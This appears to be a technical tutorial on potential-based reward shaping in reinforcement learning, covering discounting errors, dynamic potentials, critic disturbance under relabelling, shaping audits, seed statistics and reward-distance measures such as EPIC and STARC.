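Suppose the shaping reward omits γ and is just Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A dead end has a potential of 0.9, and the goal is 20 steps away along a route where every state has a potential of 0.2. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the goal's potential is 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first step out loses 0.7 and the last step adds 0.99^19 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.66. Leaving returns −0.04 and staying returns 0, so the best policy is to stay in the dead end. If the shaping reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, leaving is better by 0.83, the discounted value of reaching the goal.

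Language models that write whole reward functions can introduce the same error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 do not enforce the discount correction, and do not claim invariance. It is safer to ask the model only for Φ and let the training code compute the difference.

### The order of operations

Clipping and normalisation should come before shaping. For an agent decision that covers k time steps, the reward it learns from is

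processed task reward + γ^k Φ(s') − Φ(s),

with Φ(s') replaced by zero where the rules above require it. For most agents, k = 1.

Clipping the sum of the task and shaping rewards can let the agent gain reward by repeating a loop, which potential-based shaping normally prevents. Suppose the potential rises from 0 to 3 in three equal steps, a fourth step returns the agent to the start, and none of these steps gives a task reward. At γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and −3. Clipping to between −1 and 1 changes the last reward to −1. Repeating the loop forever then gives a discounted return of about 49, far more than a success reward of 1. Clipping the task reward before adding the shaping reward may still change the task, but the shaping adds no further change.

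Normalisation needs the same order, because a divisor that changes during training would otherwise stop the shaping terms from telescoping. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the two parts separately and perhaps normalising them separately, but calls this an implementation choice, not a condition for invariance. That is true only if the divisor is fixed. Subtracting a running average from the reward is a separate problem, because it shifts the reward without applying the rule for terminal states.

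When an agent repeats an action for k steps or learns from k-step returns, the discounted shaping rewards over those steps telescope to γ^k Φ(s') − Φ(s), where s and s' are the first and last states. The designer can therefore compute this difference once for the whole interval. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, using γ instead of γ^k makes the shaping reward 0.035 too large each time the agent arrives at a state with potential 0.9. If a time limit cuts the interval short after two steps and the agent bootstraps, the exponent is 2.

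The exponent on γ in the shaping term has to match the discount on the next state's value in the learning target. For example, many Atari agents repeat each action for four frames but discount only once per action. The shaping term should then use γ, not γ⁴, and the code should add it after summing the rewards from the four frames.

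## Updating the potential while the agent learns

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, but a designer may want to keep training the potential as the agent reaches new states. Shaping can remain exact as the potential changes if the training code handles the scores correctly. The critic is a harder problem because it has learned to offset the old potential, so its value estimates are wrong as soon as a new one replaces it.

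### Scoring each state once

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. Let Φ(s, t) be the score of state s at time t. If the agent arrives in s at time t and in s' at time t', the shaping term is

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t).

The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves. Under the usual conditions on the final potential, the sum of the shaping rewards therefore telescopes to −Φ(s₀, t₀), however much the potential changes along the way.

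This works only if the code stores a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts that same value when the agent leaves. In the corridor example, the imperfect potential has values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and an update might raise state 1 from 0.6 to 0.9 while the agent is there. If the code subtracts the original 0.6 when the agent leaves, the shaping total is still −0.5. If it recomputes the potential and subtracts 0.9, the total is −0.5 − 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.77. When updates happen at every step, this mistake penalises the agent for visiting states whose potential is rising, which may be the states it has just found to be promising.

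Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with potentials that never converge. They trained a tabular Q-learner on a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each state the agent entered got a random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the potential was random between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, so it tended to be higher farther from the goal. Over 100 runs of each version, the agents learned the shortest route, but they took longer than agents without shaping.

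These potentials are erratic, but their averages stay fixed. A tabular learner averages over many visits, so the second version acts like a fixed potential equal to half the distance to the goal, plus noise. The maze therefore doesn't test a potential that drifts steadily in one direction.

Shaping is no longer equivalent to using the potential as starting values when the potential changes during learning. Suppose the potential of state 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.9 before the agent first steps there from state 0. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped learner raises its entry for that step by 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5) = 0.155. An unshaped learner that started from the original potential raises its entry by only 0.02. No choice of starting values can account for the change in advance. The unshaped learner would match only if all its entries for state 1 were increased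 by 0.3 when the potential changed.

### What relabelling does to the critic

An off-policy agent also learns from transitions it recorded under earlier potentials. VLM-PBRS, which fits a potential to a vision-language model's comparisons, recomputes every shaping reward in the replay buffer after each update. Bahrpeyma points out that this differs from Devlin and Kudenko's construction. In a relabelled transition, the scores of the current and next states both come from the newest potential, so between updates the agent faces an ordinary task with a fixed potential. Each update changes the task but not its optimal policies. If only the next state's score were replaced, the shaping rewards would no longer telescope.

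The critic, however, has learned to predict Q − Φ_old, while the correct prediction is now Q − Φ_new. Its error is Δ(s) = Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s), the same for every action in a state, so the agent's choices don't change immediately. They can change once the critic starts learning from the new labels. If the critic was accurate before the update and the action leads to s' with certainty, its learning target is

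r + γΦ_new(s') − Φ_new(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ_old(s')] = Q(s, a) − Φ_new(s) + γΔ(s').

The last term favours actions that lead to states whose scores have just risen.

Suppose the critic has learned the corridor perfectly and an update then raises state 1's score from 0.6 to 0.9, its optimal value. Each round moves every entry in the table all the way to its target. The table below shows the value of going forward minus the value of the alternative.

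| Rounds since relabelling | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.171 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.351 | 0.171 | −0.080 |
| 2 | −0.162 | 0 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.113 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.081 | 0.171 | 0.190 |

After one round, an agent next to the goal moves away from it. After two rounds, an agent in state 0 prefers to move toward the wall. The critic recovers fully after five rounds, but at γ = 0.99 recovering from the same jump would take 29 rounds. For a DQN, each round requires at least one refresh of the target network.

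Small, evenly spread updates weaken the effect because state 1's values fall while the error spreads. In the corridor, the lead in state 2 then drops only to about 0.09, so the agent still enters the goal. At γ = 0.99, the lead starts at only 0.02, and even small updates reverse it.

This disturbance is also how a new potential influences the agent. The critic's output plus the current potential acts as a critic for the plain task, and an update shifts that sum by Δ. Updates are more likely to help early in training, when the shift may bring a poor critic closer to the true values. Once the critic is accurate, any shift makes it worse, even if the new potential is better than the old one, as in this example.

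PPO's critic has the same problem, although PPO has no replay buffer. Even if the designer updates the potential only between rollouts, the critic starts the next rollout with an error of Δ.

### Four ways to handle an update

Leaving the old labels in the buffer takes the least computation. Both scores in each transition then come from the same version of the potential, but the version differs between transitions. VLM-PBRS's buffer of 200,000 transitions, with an update every 4,000 steps, would mix about 50 versions.

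Such a mixture can create a loop with a positive return. Suppose the agent recorded its steps back from state 1 before the update and all its other steps afterwards. Replay then combines a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 for arriving in state 1 with a penalty of only 0.6 for stepping back. Under these labels, moving between states 1 and 0 forever is worth 0.68 from state 1, while going straight to the goal is worth 0. If the agent tries the loop, its new steps back receive the larger penalty and gradually correct the error. An agent that learns only from logged data would never collect these corrective steps.

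Relabelling removes the inconsistency but requires new scores. With VLM-PBRS's settings, rescoring the whole buffer takes about 50 evaluations per environment step, which is practical for a small network but not for a large language model. The agent can get the same rewards by scoring only the transitions it draws for each batch.

A designer can also add the potential to the critic's output and train on the plain reward, which leaves no shaping labels to update. If the trained network and the target network both use the newest potential, the updates are the same as with relabelling and cause the same disturbance shown in the table. Keeping the old potential in the target network until its next refresh avoids the disturbance, because the targets stay the same while the trained part learns to offset the change. The new potential then has little influence in states the agent replays often, though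 it may still help where data are scarce.

Finally, the designer can freeze the potential after a set time. The critic then has to adjust only once more, and the 1999 theorem applies to the rest of training. Without a freeze, the effects of small changes can accumulate. If the potential changes by at most d in any state per round, the error of a table learner that makes full updates can settle as high as γd/(1 − γ), which is 99d at γ = 0.99. In the worst case, a drift of 0.001 per round could sustain an error of about 0.1, five times the action gap next to the goal. However, a frozen potential can't improve in states the agent reaches later. A reasonable compromise is to update the potential until the agent succeeds regularly and then freeze it.

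### When the guarantee holds

Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether policy invariance is still guaranteed when the potential changes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, which introduced VLM-PBRS, claims that it is, citing Devlin and Kudenko. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Length Value Model* that the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the potential changes along with the policy.

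Zhang, Yang and colleagues train a network to predict how much of a language model's answer remains. With n tokens left, the target is −(1 − γⁿ), which rises toward zero as the answer nears its end. They propose using this prediction as a potential, set to zero at the end of the answer. If the predictions are exact and the shaping uses the same γ, each token earns a shaping reward of 1 − γ unless it changes the expected length of the answer. Reinforcement learning can change the length of the model's answers and make the predictor outdated. They recommend training the predictor first and then freezing it, but they ran no reinforcement learning experiments with it.

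Each claim is correct for some procedures, as the table shows.

| Procedure | What the theorems guarantee |
|---|---|
| Score each state on arrival, reuse the score on leaving | Complete returns rank policies as in the original task (2012 theorem) |
| Relabel the buffer with the newest potential | Each successive task has the original optimal policies (1999 theorem) |
| Replay labels from several potentials | Nothing, because the scores need not cancel |
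| Score a state again on leaving, after an update | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Freeze the potential | The 1999 theorem applies from then on |

VLM-PBRS relabels its buffer, so the optimal policies stay the same, as the paper claims, but the theorem it cites covers a different procedure. Neither the fixed-potential theorem nor the 2012 theorem shows that the critic can keep up with the changing tasks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues are right about the fixed-potential theorem, but the 2012 theorem would cover a changing length predictor if the trainer scored each partial answer once and reused the score. Adamczyk and colleagues make a similar distinction for Bootstrapped Reward Shaping. They supply a separate convergence proof because their potential changes with training updates instead of environment steps.

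Bahrpeyma is more cautious about potentials that depend on the learner itself, such as its value estimates, and says that they do not guarantee policy invariance in the original task. The shaping terms still telescope over a complete return if the code reuses each potential value it computes. But a critic whose only input is the environment's state can't predict how the potential will change, so the caution is justified for agents that bootstrap.

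### Turning any reward into a potential

Designers often find it easier to reward an action directly than to score states. However, a potential that depends on the action, with F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), can penalize the action it was meant to encourage. If the designer sets Φ to 1 for that action and 0 elsewhere, taking the action usually earns 0 − 1 = −1.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed learning a potential whose shaping term would reproduce any chosen advice reward A(s, a). They train a second action-value function, Φ, on the reward −A while the agent learns the task. Once Φ has converged for the current policy, it satisfies

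Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γE[Φ(s', a')],

so the shaping term γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a) on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that only the initial potential, Φ₀, remains in the shaped values. If Φ starts at zero everywhere, the agent could then follow its shaped values without changing the optimal policy.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in this argument. The remaining term is Φ₀ only for the first state and action the agent visits. For a decision at time t, the sum starts at time t, which gives

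Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a).

As with any potential that depends on the action, the agent has to add the current value, Φ_t(s, a), back before choosing.

The two properties claimed for the 2015 method also conflict. If the shaping reward equals A on average and the agent follows its shaped values, it maximizes the task reward plus A. With a bonus of 0.3 for every forward step in the corridor, the agent would again pace between states 1 and 2 instead of entering the goal.

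### Why the original tests missed the flaw

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested only helpful advice. On a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received this reward directly learned to loop and avoid the goal, while agents with the learned potential reached the goal faster than unshaped ones. This seems to contradict the argument above, but the potential may not have had time to cause the same loop, because the shaping reward matches the advice only once Φ has converged and each run lasted only 100 episodes.

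The second test was Cart Pole, with advice to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. In the last tenth of training, agents with the learned potential balanced the pole for an average of 9,982 of 10,000 steps, compared with 9,511 for direct advice and 5,115 without advice. Each method had its own tuned discount. At a shared discount of 0.8, the figures were 8,662, 6,357 and 5,115, in the same order. The advantage is large, but the agent's goal in Cart Pole is to keep going as long as possible, so looping does little harm.

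Behboudian and colleagues used a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, and advice that gave a reward of 1 for moving away from it. With a discount factor of 0.3, an agent next to the goal that steps away and back forever gets a discounted return of about 1.10, slightly more than the 1 it gets for entering the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration, while agents that added Φ_t back did.

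However, when the advice favoured moves toward the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than unshaped ones. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice makes Φ more negative over time. The agent adds back the latest Φ, which is lower than the values in its earlier shaping rewards, so the correction penalises the advised actions.

### Using the advice outside the reward

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the task reward alone. The agent learns Q from the plain reward and Φ from the negated advice, and when acting greedily it picks the action with the highest

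Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls linearly to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that the advice has no direct influence, and the agent can converge to the optimal policy if it keeps exploring enough.

PIES found the optimal policy on the small grid with both good and bad advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than the unshaped agent on the 20 × 20 grid (50 runs) and Cart Pole (30 runs). But Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly ξ fell based on the quality of the advice. On the small grid, it reached zero after about 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice, and a slow schedule would let bad advice misdirect the agent for longer. The tests also used only tables and linear critics, so they don't show how well a deep network would recover from data the agent collected while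 following bad advice.

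## Testing whether the potential helps and leaves the task unchanged

A shaped agent can beat an unshaped one for reasons unrelated to the quality of the potential, or lose to it because of a bug in the reward code. To tell these cases apart, a designer can test the potential before training, audit the shaping rewards during training, and compare the agents on the original task reward after training.

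### Before training

The ranking test uses pairs of states whose correct order the designer knows, for example from step counts in successful runs. With 200 independent pairs, an accuracy of 60% has a 95% interval from about 53% to 67%. It is reasonable to require an interval entirely above 50% and to aim for 60% accuracy, the lowest that sped up learning when Müller and Kudenko varied the labels.

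The pairs need to come from many episodes, including some by an untrained agent. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, the 10,000 comparisons for each Meta-World task used images from only two expert runs, so they contain much less independent evidence than 10,000 independent comparisons would. Some pairs have no clear order, for example when the agent has opened a door further but lost its grip on the handle. Müller and Kudenko ranked such pairs by the object's position and used the gripper's position only to break ties. Another designer could reasonably do the reverse, so it is better to score these pairs separately.

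Overall accuracy can hide an important mistake. The swapped potential of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 ranks two of the corridor's three pairs correctly (67%), but the agent's first move depends on the pair it gets wrong. The designer should therefore also test pairs of states that the agent can reach from the same state.

The next test follows the shaping term along known good and bad runs. Its raw sign can mislead, because with Φ = V* no step on the best path through the corridor earns a positive shaping reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the term into two parts:

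F = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The part in brackets measures progress. Except on steps into terminal states, it should be positive on most steps of a good run and negative on most clearly bad steps. Steps with the wrong sign need a closer look, even if there are few of them. In the maze with the dead end, the straight-line potential falls on only one step of the correct route, but that step is the only way out.

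### Auditing the sum

During training, the code should add up each episode's discounted shaping rewards and compute

gap = (F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1)) − [γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)].

The formula should include the term γ^T Φ(s_T) only if a time limit ended the episode and the agent bootstraps from s_T. Otherwise the shaping rewards should add up to −Φ(s₀). A difference between the measured and expected sums is probably rounding error if it is less than a ten-thousandth of the largest potential, and anything larger needs an explanation.

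The table shows two logs of a straight walk through the corridor with the imperfect potential, whose values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The network scores the goal at 0.95. The correct code replaces that score with zero, while the faulty code keeps it.

| Step | Discount | F, correct | Discounted | F, faulty | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.189 | 0.21 | 0.189 |
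| 2 to goal | 0.81 | −0.9 | −0.729 | −0.045 | −0.036 |
| Sum | | | −0.5 | | 0.193 |

The correct sum is −Φ(s₀). The faulty one is too high by 0.693, which is 0.9³ × 0.95, the discounted score of the goal.

Other bugs produce different gaps. If the shaping term omits γ, the gap on this walk is 0.141, and it keeps growing as the agent visits more states with positive potentials. If the code clips shaping rewards to [−0.5, 0.5], the gap is 0.324, all from the last step. If a gap appears only in episodes during which the potential changed, this suggests that the code recomputed a state's potential when the agent left it.

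The audit can miss a bug in several ways:

- **Wrong rewards:** the log has to contain the shaping rewards the learner received, after any clipping or rescaling.
- **Wrong discount:** γ has to come from the learner's settings. If the shaping code and the audit share the same wrong value, the gap is zero.
- **Wrong rule at time limits:** suppose a time limit stops the walk at state 2. Setting the last potential to zero gives a sum of −0.5, which looks correct, but an agent that bootstraps there needs 0.229.
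- **Long episodes:** at γ = 0.99, a leftover potential of 0.9 after 1,000 steps changes the sum by only 0.00004. The code should repeat the audit from later starting points, such as ten steps before the end.

Undiscounted sums of the shaping rewards cannot replace discounted ones. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, −Φ(s₀) was 1, but the undiscounted shaping rewards in timed-out episodes summed to between 2.05 and 2.50 under the exact straight-line potential. They also tested a bonus that rewarded every increase in the same potential without penalizing decreases. Its sums were between 11.0 and 11.5, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. Nearly all of their greedy episodes contained loops.

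### Comparing agents on the task reward

The final comparison should use only the unshaped return or the success rate, measured in separate episodes. Total training reward can mislead even when the shaping is exact. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments with the shortest-path potential, three runs never learned to cross the wall. In those runs, timed-out episodes collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, while episodes that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14.

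An unshaped agent is a necessary baseline, but it can't show why shaping helped. The following controls separate the main explanations.

| Control | If it does as well as the real potential | If the real potential does better |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled potential | The gain doesn't depend on which states score highly | The content of the scores probably matters |
| Constant potential, zero at terminal states | The offset explains the gain | Differences between states matter |
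| Same potential added to the critic's output, with plain rewards | The gain comes through the critic, as the theory predicts | Something else differs, such as clipping, rescaling or the rule at episode ends |
| Φ(s') − Φ(s), without γ | The missing γ makes little difference at this scale | The missing γ harms learning |

The designer can scramble a potential over a small set of states by shuffling the scores among the states once and then keeping them fixed. Drawing a new score at every visit would test the effect of noise instead. For a network, training a copy on shuffled labels and rescaling its output to the same mean and spread is easier. This control matters because in Müller and Kudenko's experiment, even agents shaped with labels that were always wrong eventually outperformed agents with no shaping.

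The critic control also tests the code. If the rewards are left unprocessed and both agents use the same random numbers, their updates should match apart from rounding error. If the version without γ does better than the exact version with γ, the agent may be benefiting from the extra reward for being in high-potential states, so the gain is not evidence for potential-based shaping.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether a reward for standing still explained the looping runs. Agents earned this small reward because the original potential was negative. The researchers added 1 to every non-terminal potential, which turned the reward into a penalty, but two of ten new runs still never learned. The reward for standing still therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers call this test exploratory because they chose it after seeing the first results.

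### The best of several useless settings

Suppose a designer tests six scales for a potential that has no effect, using five training runs with different random seeds for each scale. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, the average of five runs has a standard error of 30%/√5, or 13.4%. The highest of six such averages is expected to be about 1.27 standard errors, or 17%, above the true mean, so the best-scoring scale would appear to help even though none of them does.

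Adamczyk and colleagues chose their Atari scales this way, and 21 of the 40 games improved by more than 10%. If shaping did nothing and every game had a spread of 30%, selection alone would produce such gains in about 27 games. A spread of 19% would produce 21. These calculations assume normally distributed scores. They don't show that the gains are false, but they make the count of 21 weak evidence that shaping helps. Selection would not easily explain the five gains of more than 100% unless scores in those games varied far more between seeds.

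The remedy is to choose a setting using some seeds and measure its gain with new ones. Adamczyk and colleagues estimate that their Atari experiments took about 1,600 GPU-days, so adding many seeds to every experiment would take a lot of compute. Choosing one scale on a few games and testing only that scale on the rest would take less.

The baseline should get as much tuning as the shaped agent, because a single setting can have a large effect. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reducing PPO's limit on policy changes from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods on one task from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake a competing method.

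### How many seeds

For two groups with the same standard deviation σ between seeds, the usual formula for detecting a true difference Δ is

n = 2(z_(α/2) + z_β)² σ²/Δ²

seeds per group. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, this is about 15.7 σ²/Δ². *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies it with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then needs 16 seeds per group, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs about 99. With a spread of 30%, as in the example above, a 20% gain needs 36 seeds.

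An experiment with five seeds can detect only large effects, and a narrow confidence interval may be luck. *CRAX* trained every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 40% of the mean score with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first runs happened to have similar scores.

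*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends bootstrap intervals for skewed scores, and a correction when a study makes many comparisons. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the runs to estimate how much the average could vary. With only five runs per group, the correction can make a statistically significant result impossible. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared ten runs with ten by checking all 184,756 ways of dividing the 20 runs into two equal groups, and corrected for nine comparisons. Five runs per group allow only 252 divisions, so even if every shaped run beat every unshaped one, the p-value would be 0.008, or 0.07 after the same correction, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

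Averages can also be misleading when some runs fail completely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of runs to limit the influence of outliers. In sparse-reward tasks, though, those outliers may be the main result. If three of ten runs never learn and the rest nearly always succeed, the ordinary mean is about 0.7, but the interquartile mean is between 0.8 and 0.9. The number of failed runs should be reported with either average. Even if all ten runs succeed, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate extends down to 72%.

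Pairing runs by seed can reduce the noise in a comparison without requiring more runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used the same 50 seeds for every method and averaged the differences between runs with the same seed. This helps only if those runs remain correlated, which is less likely once two agents start to behave differently.

### Distances that ignore shaping

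When a language model writes a complete reward function, there is no separate potential to audit. If the task reward is also available as code, the designer can measure whether the two differ by more than a potential and a change of scale. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance for this purpose called EPIC. It first converts each reward R to

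C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where the average runs over random states S and S' and random actions A. Adding a shaping term raises R(s, a, s') by γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and lowers the average by exactly the same amount, so C(R) doesn't change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1.

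The table applies EPIC to the corridor, with all four states equally likely in the averages and the six possible moves as the sample.

| Reward compared with the task reward | EPIC distance | Best policy under this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact shaping with any potential | 0 | Enters the goal |
| Bonus of 0.2 for each forward step | 0.14 | Enters the goal |
| Bonus of 0.3 for each forward step | 0.21 | Paces between states 1 and 2 |
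| Shaping without γ, potential 1, 1.2 and 1.8 | 0.06 | Never enters the goal |

EPIC correctly ignores exact shaping and detects the other three changes. But the distance doesn't rank them by harm, since one harmful reward is closer to the task reward than the harmless bonus is. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough distance guarantees a small loss. But at γ = 0.99, their bound on the loss is at least 1,600 times the product of the distance and the root-mean-square task reward, so a distance of 0.06 guarantees very little.

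The measured distance between two rewards also depends on which transitions are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues designed a misleading maze reward that was higher at a rarely visited spot than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from a random policy and 0.00005 on data from an expert, but 0.397 on data from a mixture of the two. Agents trained on the misleading reward scored about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues recommend using data that cover a wide range of plausible transitions.

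Correlating the returns of whole episodes is simpler but unreliable under shaping, because shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to each return, and this term varies when episodes start in different states. In one test, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001.

EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, for which a learned reward may return meaningless values. To address this, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD, which takes the environment's transitions into account. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that both measures can still go wrong when the data contain only a small share of the transitions, and proposes a version that tolerates such gaps better.

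*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment. One version replaces each reward with the expected value of R + γV(s') − V(s), where V is the value function of a fixed policy under R. This is the advantage, which shaping leaves unchanged. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this version's distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. But it needs a value function for each reward, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in large environments.

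Estimation error can also be large. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a copy that differed only by random shaping, although the correct distance was zero. The estimated distance to a reward with a second target was 1.26. The designer should therefore measure the distance from the task reward to several randomly shaped copies of it. A generated reward fails the test if its distance from the task reward is clearly larger than theirs.

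If the task reward isn't available as code, a person can rank sets of trajectories and check whether the generated reward ranks them the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for this agreement and proves that potential-based shaping doesn't change the score in tasks that never end.

### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering: the agent stays or circles in high-scoring states | Missing γ, clipped shaping rewards, or a reward for the score itself | Run the audit. If it passes, add the potential to the critic's output and test a constant offset |
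| Early termination: the agent ends episodes quickly without succeeding | Non-zero potential at failures, or a large negative potential with an untrained critic | Inspect the last shaping reward and count endings by type. If the audit passes, reduce the scale or offset |
| Oscillation: performance repeatedly falls and recovers, or the agent keeps reversing its moves | Updates to the potential, replayed labels from several versions, or noisy scores | Compare the drops with the update times, score the same states twice, and freeze the potential |
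| The gain vanishes with a better-tuned baseline | Shaping changed the effective learning rate, reward scale or starting values, or the designer picked a lucky setting | Tune both agents equally, run the constant and scrambled controls, and repeat the comparison with new seeds |
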